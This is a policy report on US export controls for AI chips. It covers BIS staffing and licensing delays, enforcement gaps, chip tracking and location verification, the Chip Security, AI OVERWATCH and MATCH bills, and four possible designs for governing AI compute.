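In 2024 BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police American exports of every technology with both civilian and military uses, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. BIS had grown from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, but GAO found that 104 of the 182 new positions went outside export control, to an office that protects American communications technology from foreign tampering, for example by keeping Chinese software out of cars.

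Enforcement staff grew from 171 positions to 247, but the division that reviews license applications had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The number of applications it processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from about 114 per position to about 174.

BIS could not show GAO how many people it needed. Its last bureau-wide workload study, from 2016, was supposed to guide budgets through 2022, but BIS stopped mentioning it in budget requests after 2017. By the time GAO asked why, the employees who had worked on it were gone. BIS also described a 2024 assessment but did not give GAO the model behind its numbers. Officials said unpredictable budgets discouraged them from forecasting more than a year ahead. That is understandable, but Congress can more easily turn down a request for staff when the agency can't explain how it arrived at the number. The Commerce Department agreed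 to write a long-term plan.

It is unclear how many people have left since then. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in July that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff, and her letter asked for a separate count for BIS. A trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer exporters should weigh impact of new BIS licensing transparency law* (2025) called the agency "chronically understaffed" and described significant turnover.

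#### Checks abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* reports 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries that fiscal year, about 88 percent of them done by officers stationed abroad. If there were 12 officers all year, each averaged about 135 checks, or roughly one every two working days.

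Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before shipment, compared with about 30,500 license applications processed in 2025. The rest took place after shipment, when BIS can still punish a buyer but is much less likely to recover the chips.

BIS has also made poor use of the checks it does. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) concluded that the agency had not taken adequate action to enforce export controls for China and Hong Kong. Its officers check less than 1 percent of the items exported there each year. The auditors found that managers had not made sure anyone had carried out the checks that were still open. Managers also reviewed some finished checks late and did not use them effectively against violators. BIS accepted the findings. More officers would allow BIS to check more exports, but managers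 could have followed up on existing checks without a larger budget.

#### Technical expertise and shared information

Chip companies complain that BIS has too few people who understand semiconductors. The agency seems to agree, since it has asked Congress for 38 more engineers and technical experts. A licensing officer may have to judge whether a machine sold to an older factory could help make advanced chips, and prosecutors need experts who can explain the technology in court. BIS has also had to correct several of its chip thresholds, though more engineers might not have prevented every mistake.

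The other departments that review licenses don't always see the information BIS has. BIS writes reports on how risky particular foreign buyers are, but stores them on a classified website that few people at the Defense and Energy Departments can open. Energy officials told GAO that they sometimes don't know a report exists. Reviewers have occasionally recommended denying a license just to start the formal dispute process, in which BIS shares more information, and this wastes both sides' time.

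Defense officials also said that BIS had dropped conditions the departments had agreed on from seven licenses. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases, and said the conditions repeated the exporter's own promises or did not apply to the sale. BIS may have been right about all five, but the Defense Department learned of the changes only when it looked up old licenses as precedents.

### How long does a license take?

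Waiting times for export licenses have clearly risen, but the published figures measure different things. BIS reports an average for all the applications it processes. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports data that the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members. Two surveys asked companies about their own experience: CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from early 2026, and the US-China Business Council's, from July 2026, which Zheng describes in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*.

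| Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | all processed applications, fiscal 2023 | average of 38 days |
| BIS | all processed applications, 2024 | average of 60 days |
| BIS | all processed applications, 2025 | average of 62 days |
| Transport Topics | chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan, first half of 2025 | average of 76 days |
| CSIS | 31 companies, early 2026 | 56% report an average above 180 days |
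| Zheng | 31 companies, July 2026 | 66% have had applications pending for at least three months |

BIS took 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 days in 2023. Critics of the Trump administration often cite this increase, but nearly all of it had happened by 2024, under President Biden, and a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025. BIS also processed about 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, so a surge in applications can't explain the slowdown, although staff losses or more careful reviews might.

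The official average also leaves out applications that are still waiting. Suppose BIS receives 100 applications, decides 80 in 50 days each, and leaves the other 20 undecided for the rest of the year. Its average for that year will be 50 days, however long the other 20 have waited. The official figures and the companies' complaints can therefore both be accurate.

Both surveys probably overstate the typical delay. CSIS found its respondents through three industry associations, and about two thirds were chip companies, whose applications tend to be difficult. Companies with bad experiences were also more likely to answer. The US-China Business Council represents companies that do business in China and want easier licensing. Some of its percentages come from only 20 or 21 answers.

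Even so, a company's compliance staff should know how long an application has been waiting, and 31 percent of the council's respondents had applications that had waited one to two years. The respondents' claims about competition deserve more suspicion. Zheng reports that 82 percent of companies had pending applications for products with comparable foreign alternatives, but companies seeking permission to sell a product have an interest in describing it as replaceable.

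Several companies told CSIS that license applications for exports to China seemed to wait at the last stage until BIS's leaders decided on a policy. The 20 exporters for whom China was a main market reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 for the 7 others. These groups are small, and applications for China may take longer because they need closer review. But if the companies are right about the cause of the delay, hiring more licensing officers would do little to shorten it.

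#### Is a slow license a bad thing?

A long wait for a license to sell to China works like a temporary refusal, which supporters of strict controls may welcome. BIS argues that its predecessors approved too much. By its count, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, mostly SMIC and Huawei, while BIS granted 16 in the last nine months of 2025. The comparison is one-sided because it leaves out approvals for Chinese buyers that aren't on the list, such as the 879,000 AI chips that BIS had approved by May 2026.

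Those approvals also suggest that BIS can move quickly when its leaders want it to. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, reportedly pressed staff to speed up the H200 licenses while other exporters were waiting. Delaying chip sales to Canada or Japan does nothing to keep the chips from China unless someone suspects the buyer will pass them on.

#### The Netherlands and Japan

Companies familiar with foreign systems told CSIS that most allied governments finish their reviews within 60 days. That is close to BIS's average of 62 days, so the companies may be comparing their hardest American cases with ordinary foreign ones. Comparing reviews for the same product and destination would be more useful.

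Dutch and Japanese officials also have a narrower job than their US counterparts. The most sensitive Dutch sales involve one company, ASML, and a small staff can get to know its machines well. Neither government has to apply anything as broad as the US foreign direct product rule.

A small agency may review applications quickly and still miss false ones. When Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sold their milling equipment to the Soviet Union, licensing officials in Japan and Norway believed the companies' false paperwork. Both countries have strengthened their systems since the 1980s, but a short review time doesn't show that officials would catch a false application today.

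### A year of doubt about a chip rule

The most avoidable failure began in May 2025, when the agency announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but did not move an older license requirement back to its original place in the regulations. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed a license for advanced AI chips wherever in the world they received them. In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, to a different part of the regulations as part of a broader requirement covering every country.

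An exporter with an order from a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia now could not tell whether the old requirement for such sales still applied. It was in a section that BIS had promised not to enforce against sales to Malaysia in general, so the promise might have suspended the old requirement along with the new one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security answered more than a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on May 31, 2026. The agency said the license requirement had never lapsed because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. It added that legitimate data center operators could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice.

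Critics took the guidance as an admission that the controls had not been enforced. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favors tough controls, infers that American companies had illegally sold chips to Chinese firms abroad. The permission to keep using existing chips is consistent with that, but it is weak evidence because BIS may have wanted to reassure operators who had done nothing wrong. Warren's letter quotes a more specific press report that China may have gained thousands of advanced chips through an oversight, but that figure is not an official count.

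Lawyers writing for Mondaq were more cautious than FDD, warning that confusion across the industry could have led to accidental violations. That confusion would also be a problem for prosecutors, because a seller accused of ignoring the requirement could point to BIS's announcement and say it had misunderstood the rule in good faith. A paragraph in the original press release would have removed that excuse, and BIS published three other pieces of chip guidance the same day.

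#### Was the announcement itself legal?

Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject the rule through a special procedure. The Commerce Department never sent Congress or GAO its press release on the Diffusion Rule. It argued that the release was only the first step toward repealing the rule, and that the rest described to the public how officials intended to use their discretion.

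On May 12, 2026, GAO accepted half of that argument. It agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final, but found that the order telling staff not to enforce the rule against anyone was final, because it suspended legal duties for every company the rule covered. Commerce therefore should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress. In the decision, which Warren had printed in the Congressional Record (2026), GAO also noted that Commerce published two versions of the press release. Commerce wrote in one that it had "announced" the repeal and in the other that it had "initiated" it.

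The ruling changed little in practice because, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, GAO cannot force BIS to enforce a rule. But it left exporters in an absurd position, since the Diffusion Rule was legally in force and the policy of ignoring it, in GAO's view, had no legal effect.

BIS sent a regulation repealing parts of the rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) in Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking. The formal repeal did not come until November 2026, eighteen months after the press release.

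### Who decides whom BIS restricts?

BIS added 465 names to the Entity List in 2023 and 142 in 2025. In a letter dated July 29, 2026, Warren wrote that it had added none since October 9, 2025. Later in the letter she asks why there were only four additions in 2026, apparently confusing additions with the four regulatory notices she mentions elsewhere. Warren politically opposes the administration, but BIS publishes every addition, so anyone can check the count. She also cites a Reuters report that the government had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek.

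The pause in new listings is more harmful because BIS has also suspended the Affiliates Rule. While both measures are in effect, a listed company's new subsidiary can buy many American goods that its parent can't. Chips that need a license for every Chinese buyer are still restricted.

Trade talks are the most likely reason for the pause. The last additions came three weeks before Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on their truce, and new listings would have risked upsetting it. In November 2026 the two governments extended the truce, and with it the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, by only two months. BIS therefore can't say whether the rule will be in force in February, although DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) presents the extension as good news for trade. The uncertainty makes planning difficult for companies and for the officials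 who would have to enforce the rule.

Whether a company is listed may now depend more on the state of the trade talks than on what the company has done. Presidents are entitled to trade one national interest against another, and export control law covers foreign policy as well as security. Bargaining can even strengthen the controls. BIS says that recent trade agreements commit several countries to align their export rules with American ones and to cooperate on enforcement, which would help if those countries follow through.

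#### Relying on the companies

BIS has always depended on exporters to classify their products, check their customers and report their own mistakes. For AI chips, it depends heavily on one exporter, Nvidia. Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the government's request, and its lawyer passed on Chinese buyers' comments about the conditions for H200 sales. On November 30, 2026, the day before House committees questioned its chief executive, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export control program (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Nvidia can probably spot suspicious orders sooner than any official, but it loses money whenever it refuses one.

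Six technical advisory committees used to give BIS advice from a range of companies. Zheng reports that since 2025 the agency has cut most of its contact with all but the one on emerging technology. Half of the companies that answered named the lack of meetings as a problem, making it the most common procedural complaint. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also finds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry while emphasizing enforcement.

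BIS still relies on companies' knowledge, but since the committees were cut back, more of it seems to arrive through private contacts. Several firms told CSIS that they had hired lawyers with personal connections at BIS just to find out what was happening to their applications. Small companies can rarely afford that. A bipartisan Senate bill would set up technical advisory committees as part of a wider licensing reform (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*).

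### The administration's reply

The administration says it inherited weak enforcement and has made it much stronger. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that many businesses used to treat penalties as an ordinary cost. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In February 2026, the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment.

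Totals like these depend on a few large cases. One company, Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025. Indictments are a steadier measure, and they rose from 112 to 162. But not all of this enforcement concerns advanced technology. The agency's list of recent convictions includes guns sent to Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and false papers in a stolen-car scheme, and agents who work on those cases have less time for chips.

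Large fines should make companies like Applied Materials more careful, but they are a weaker threat to a shell company in Southeast Asia that can close as soon as it has shipped the chips onward.

Kessler also conceded that BIS's enforcement resources are "spread too thin" and asked Congress for a large increase:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
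| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The totals in the first row come from Mondaq's *BIS budget request FY2027 expect tougher export control enforcement*, and the rest from Kessler. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The requested 290 agents and 23 support specialists would cost nearly $152 million. Penalties in 2025 were twice that amount, but they could be much lower in a year without a case the size of Cadence.

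Congress may not give BIS all the funding it requests. For fiscal 2026, BIS asked for $303 million and got $235 million. That was still a 23 percent increase, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, and several members of Congress from both parties backed stronger enforcement.

### What could money fix?

A bigger budget would help investigations most. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports that each enforcement officer handles an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. If the number of officers grew in line with the requested positions and the work stayed the same, that would fall to about 12 cases and 8 or 9 leads. The real drop would be smaller because new officers would find new cases. The money could also pay for more visits abroad and for computer systems that let all the reviewing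 departments see the same files.

It would not have ended the confusion over the Diffusion Rule or added any company to the Entity List. In both cases BIS had the legal power to act but needed a decision from its leaders or the White House. The same is true of license applications for exports to China that are waiting for a policy.

A third weakness is that the technology changes faster than regulators write rules. After the October 2023 rule, BIS took about 17 months to require a license for the H20. It took 26 months after the first chip rule to restrict high-bandwidth memory, and about three years to issue a rule on rented computing after asking for comments. When it issued that rule, BIS explained that rapid advances in cloud computing had made it easier to use American chips from abroad (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The best Chinese models trail American ones by roughly three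 to nine months, so each of these delays lasted longer than the lead the controls were supposed to protect.

Most of this delay probably came from noticing the problem, agreeing on a response within the government and winning over allies. The legal process for making rules explains little of it, because the 2018 export control act lets BIS issue a final rule without first asking for public comments, and a letter to one company can take effect the same day. More engineers could shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. But acting faster leaves less time to catch mistakes. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took effect immediately and cut off Americans as well as foreigners.

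Even a well-staffed BIS would usually be behind, because it has to publish its restrictions to be fair to exporters, and chip designers and buyers can then start looking for gaps. With better staff and quicker decisions, it might close those gaps in a few months instead of one to three years.

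## What would a workable gatekeeping institution need?

A workable institution would control a few items that few countries make, know where those items are, and give quick answers under rules that trade negotiators can't easily bargain away. Congress may soon provide part of this through the annual defense bill, released on December 8, 2026, which includes measures to track chips, limit sales to China and press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. No single agency can do the whole job, because chip controls require cooperation from the other countries that make chipmaking equipment, dangerous models require a domestic regulator, and limits on what China builds for itself require China's agreement.

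### Eight requirements

| Requirement | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| A narrow target | Congress put every satellite part on the munitions list, and some friendly customers switched to European makers |
| Thresholds revised on a schedule | The computer limit for military buyers in China stayed at 2,000 MTOPS for over three years, when machines twice as fast were too common to control |
| Technical staff | BIS assumed that slow links would make a chip poor at training, so Nvidia could sell the A800 for a year |
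| Knowledge of where chips are | Nvidia could not at first find 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips |
| Cooperation from supplier countries | China needs a license for an American etching tool but not for the Japanese equivalent |
| Fast decisions with reasons and appeal | Some exporters wait more than six months for an answer, and Anthropic had to cut off its customers on verbal evidence |
| Distance from trade bargaining | BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule when China threatened mineral supplies |
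| A stated test for ending a control | Commercial satellites stayed on the munitions list until 2014, years after China could buy them elsewhere |

Some of these requirements conflict. Officials who can revise a threshold every year can also give it up in a negotiation. Congress can prevent this by writing the number into law, but then the number goes out of date. A reasonable compromise is for the law to set the threshold's purpose and review dates and let the agency choose the number.

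The purpose of the controls has to be settled first because it determines which way the threshold should move. The November 2026 limit on rented computing is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, then in two years 760 H100s will do what about 6,800 do today. To keep a particular ability out of reach, BIS would have to cut the limit to 4 million TPP after a year and to 1.3 million, or 84 H100s, after two. It would soon be licensing ordinary businesses. To preserve an American lead, BIS could leave the limit alone or even raise it as American clusters grow, and it could sustain that policy much longer.

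Speed and fairness are easier to reconcile. Officials could stop a sale or a model at once, but the stop would lapse after, say, ten days unless they gave written reasons, which a panel outside the agency could then review. Commerce could still have suspended Fable on a Friday evening, but it would have had to give its reasons within ten days to keep the suspension in place for all eighteen. At present, applicants appeal to the official who heads BIS, and the 2018 export control act exempts most of the agency's decisions from ordinary review in court.

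A gatekeeping institution cannot realistically be kept entirely separate from bargaining, since presidents conduct foreign policy and are tempted at every summit to bargain over controls. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump on his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Congress can at least make such bargains public by requiring notice and a security assessment before an agency suspends a control.

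A test for ending a control could use the existing definition of foreign availability. An independent panel would report every year on whether Chinese buyers can get enough comparable chips from other sources. If they can, the control would lapse unless Congress renewed it. The panel would have to measure supply independently, because exporters tend to exaggerate foreign competition and Huawei has reason to exaggerate its own output.

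### Chip registries and inspections

A chip registry lists every controlled chip by serial number, with its owner, location and user. Whoever sells or moves a chip has to update the entry. This works like plutonium accounting, except that inspectors can count chips exactly. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, and a database with that many entries is small by commercial standards.

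Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, and an inspector asks to see *n* of them chosen at random, then:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed failed to find about 37 percent of the chips. An inspector who asked to see ten chips chosen at random by serial number would have had a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent were missing, the inspector would have to check about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance. A missing chip is only a reason to ask questions, since it may turn up in another warehouse.

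The formula assumes that the inspector chooses which chips to check and that the operator has no time to move any. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent such preparation.

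A registry also creates a privacy risk. The amount of computing a company owns is a commercial secret, and a spy who obtained the complete list would learn where America's allies keep their AI capacity. The agency could reduce this risk by storing the list in separate parts and letting inspectors see only the entries for the site they are visiting.

### How a chip can prove where it is

In the usual design for location verification, a trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a signal. The chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes this design to Grunewald.

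Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in Johor, just across the water. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler who sent the signal by radio, which travels at about 300 km per millisecond, would extend the 10-millisecond range to 1,500 km, well short of the Chinese mainland.

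A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because cables take detours and busy equipment holds signals up. Officials would need more servers and tighter time limits near China's borders. Bangkok, for example, is just over 800 km from the southern tip of Yunnan, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server there would not rule out China.

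GPS would be a poor substitute because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. Transformer also notes that the timing method doesn't reveal a chip's exact location or the data it is processing.

One obvious way for a smuggler to get around the test is to copy the secret key that identifies the chip and use it on a computer near the landmark server. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticizes a draft of the Chip Security Act for not specifying how officials would verify location if someone broke into the protected part of the chip. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a smuggler supplying a large data center would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. That is a good argument about the clusters that matter for training, but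 a weaker one about smuggling a few servers.

The other way is to disconnect the chip. The missed reports would then alert officials, but repairs and power cuts would also cause missed reports. If a million exported chips are due to report once a week and one in a thousand fails to do so for an innocent reason, BIS would get 1,000 false alarms a week. It would need a quick way to dismiss most of them.

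The basic technique for tracking chips is clearly feasible, but how well it holds up against a determined cheat is untested. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says that Nvidia's own representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that prototypes already run on H100s. Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centers, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*. But Google wants its system to work, which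 makes it an easier case than tracking chips whose holders may be trying to hide them.

Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a location feature could give hackers a new way into systems that use the chips. Attackers can probe software that has to answer outside signals, and the same flaw could exist in every data center. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chips already report their temperature and power use, so location would be a small addition. But operators choose whether to send those reports outside the building. The risk seems acceptable if the chip sends only its identity and independent testers try to break the software before anyone requires it.

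### Checks by cloud providers

A location check can't show who is renting a chip, so controls on remote access depend on the companies that rent out computing.

A useful customer check would establish who owns and controls the customer, who is paying, and how much computing related customers rent in total. The provider would repeat the check when use grows suddenly. It can also monitor how the chips are used without reading the customer's data. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while serving users produces traffic that rises and falls with the time of day. These patterns could help a provider notice that a customer who claims to run a shopping site is training a language model, though the customer could disguise them at some cost.

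Shell companies are the main weakness. A Chinese lab could rent computing through several firms in different countries, each with a local director and a modest order. A single provider can't see the others' customers, so someone would have to compare records across providers. Small customers would find that intrusive, and checking them would bring little benefit, so it makes sense to exempt anyone who rents too little computing to train a powerful model.

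### The three bills in Congress

The negotiated defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published on December 8 includes the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three by July with bipartisan support (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The House could vote within days, but the Senate must also pass the bill and the President must sign it.

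#### Chip Security Act

This act would require exported data center AI chips to have a security mechanism that lets officials check for diversion. The June 2026 text (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) allows site audits, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or timed location signals. Commerce would choose among these and could choose differently by country. It would report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and have the mechanisms in place within a year, which would be December 2027 if the bill becomes law this month.

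Commerce could also keep a registry of each chip's location and user, but would not have to. Rehman would make the registry compulsory, because it would help with enforcement now and could help verify a treaty later. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, by which time an AI chip sold today will be several generations old. The March version of the text required companies to report chips that fail the check, but the June version says only that the final rule "may include" this requirement. The December text could differ from both.

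The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or physical changes to chips. This addresses some security worries but rules out the most tamper-resistant designs for now. The obligation applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of restricted chips that may already be in China.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That is cheap compared with the $11 billion a year that Nanos and colleagues suspect the smuggling trade is worth. But the team would be very small, and in the example above, each of the ten would face 100 false alarms a week.

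#### AI OVERWATCH Act

Under the US defense bill described in 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, Commerce would have to refuse every license to sell chips above a certain performance to companies from China and other countries of concern. It could change that limit only after 18 months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that this would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for those 18 months. For weaker controlled chips, sales to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the maker supplies to American customers, and Commerce would have to send Congress the application and the draft license at least 15 days before approving a sale.

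The bill would also require Commerce to license remote access above a certain scale, which would give the November rule a stronger legal basis without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act. To address distillation, the bill would give Commerce 210 days to decide whether to blacklist operators of the fake account networks that collect models' answers.

Fixing the limit for 18 months would have prevented the quick reversals over the H20, and the notice to Congress would make any bargain visible. However, officials could not tighten or loosen the limit if a new chip made it pointless after six months. Still, 18 months is short enough that the limit should not do the damage that fixed computer thresholds did in the 1990s, provided Commerce actually reviews it when the period ends.

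#### MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would restrict chipmaking equipment. According to a summary by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), the bill as introduced gave allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions, after which BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to all their chipmaking tools built with American technology. McGuire says the negotiators softened the original bill. 부산일보 reports that the December text still covers ASML's immersion lithography machines and advanced bonding equipment, the kind Besi can currently sell to China without a license.

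Foreign-owned plants that already exist in China would be exempt from the new countrywide equipment controls as long as their owners stay outside the countries of concern. This should spare Samsung and SK Hynix and remove South Korea's best reason to resist. The Dutch government has called it unacceptable for the law to apply outside the United States.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that putting the equipment controls into law would make them almost impossible to change. That matters less for lithography controls than for chip controls, because a limit on a class of machine doesn't go out of date every year. It would still be a problem if Chinese toolmakers caught up and the law had no test for ending the control.

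### Four possible designs

**A stronger BIS** would require the least new legislation. Congress could fund the agency's request, make the registry compulsory, set deadlines for decisions and create an outside appeals panel. It could also reward people who report illegal exports to BIS. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) announced that the Senate had unanimously passed a bill to do this. The Foundation for American Innovation compares the idea to the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program. Rewards are well suited to catching smugglers because warehouse workers and accountants often know things that a visiting inspector can't see. But even the best-run BIS would have no authority over a Japanese toolmaker that uses no American parts, and it would still have to suspend a rule if the President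 ordered it to.

**A club of supplier states** would include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The members would agree on a short list of equipment, memory and chips to control, and tell each other when they refused a license. If one refused a sale, the others would refuse it too, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The club would have to be separate from the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block decisions. It would probably also have to be informal, because most of these governments don't recognize Taiwan as a state, but CoCom worked for over forty years without a treaty.

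Members would give up unequal amounts of business, so a club that asked the Dutch to forgo Besi's sales to China would need to offer something in return, such as orders from new American factories. The MATCH Act relies on a threat instead. Threats can work quickly, and American tools are hard to replace, but CoCom's members cooperated partly because they shared the fear that motivated the embargo. Toolmakers that comply only under pressure have a strong reason to design their products without American parts, as Europe's satellite makers tried to do.

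**A domestic licensing body** would regulate what American developers build and release, whoever the customers are. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposal, leading labs would have to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and host evaluators on site. The government could block dangerous training runs. A lab with a much stronger new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

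The existing system is much weaker. The executive order of June 2026 made pre-release review voluntary, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models, relies on companies' consent. A House bill introduced in July would require audits and transparency reports from the leading developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It grew out of a broader proposal that would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Audits and reports would give officials information, but Amodei's version would also let them block a release.

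Licensing at home avoids the worst problem with the June order against Anthropic, since nobody has to check a user's nationality. It can also directly secure time for safety work. But it would slow only American labs. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of their roughly three-month lead over released Chinese models, although their unreleased models put them somewhat further ahead. Supporters of such a wait therefore have a reason to want effective chip controls too.

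**A US-China arrangement** could cover dangers both governments fear, such as models that help criminals attack power grids or AI systems that improve themselves without supervision. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Neither the dialogue nor the channel sets any limits, so there is nothing to verify yet.

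If the two countries agreed on limits, each would declare its large data centers and the chips in them. Inspectors would compare the declarations with factory output, electricity use and satellite images. Outside observation alone would be too imprecise. Epoch AI's highest estimate for the Horinger campus is about four times its lowest, so satellites could reveal a huge hidden site but couldn't show that a known site held twice its permitted number of chips.

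Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. A lab could save copies of a model at intervals during training, and inspectors could rerun a few short, randomly chosen stretches to check that the records are genuine. Both sides would worry that inspectors would leave with the weights, so they would need a sealed room or a computer that neither side could tamper with. Nobody has shown that such a system works between rivals. As training becomes more efficient, a small hidden cluster would also become more dangerous every year.

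| Requirement | Stronger BIS | Supplier club | Domestic licensing | US-China arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow target | Partly: it also polices guns and aircraft parts | Yes: a short list of tools, memory and chips | Yes: only the strongest models | Yes, if limited to a few shared dangers |
| Scheduled thresholds | Yes, if Congress sets dates | Partly: members must agree | Yes | No: each change needs new talks |
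| Technical staff | Partly: depends on the budget | Yes: members can pool experts | Partly: labs compete for the same people | Partly: each side must accept the other's inspectors |
| Knows where chips are | Yes, with a registry | Yes, with factory records too | No | Partly: hidden sites remain |
| Supplier cooperation | No | Yes | Not needed for American models | Not needed if both sides comply |
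| Fast, reasoned, open to appeal | Yes, with deadlines and an outside panel | Partly: each government decides for itself | Yes, if the law provides for it | No: disputes go to diplomats |
| Distance from trade bargaining | No: the President can suspend rules | Partly: other members would object | Partly: it regulates American firms | No: everything is negotiable |
| Test for ending | Yes, if Congress writes one | Yes, if members agree on one | Yes, if Congress writes one | Yes: either side can leave if the other cheats |

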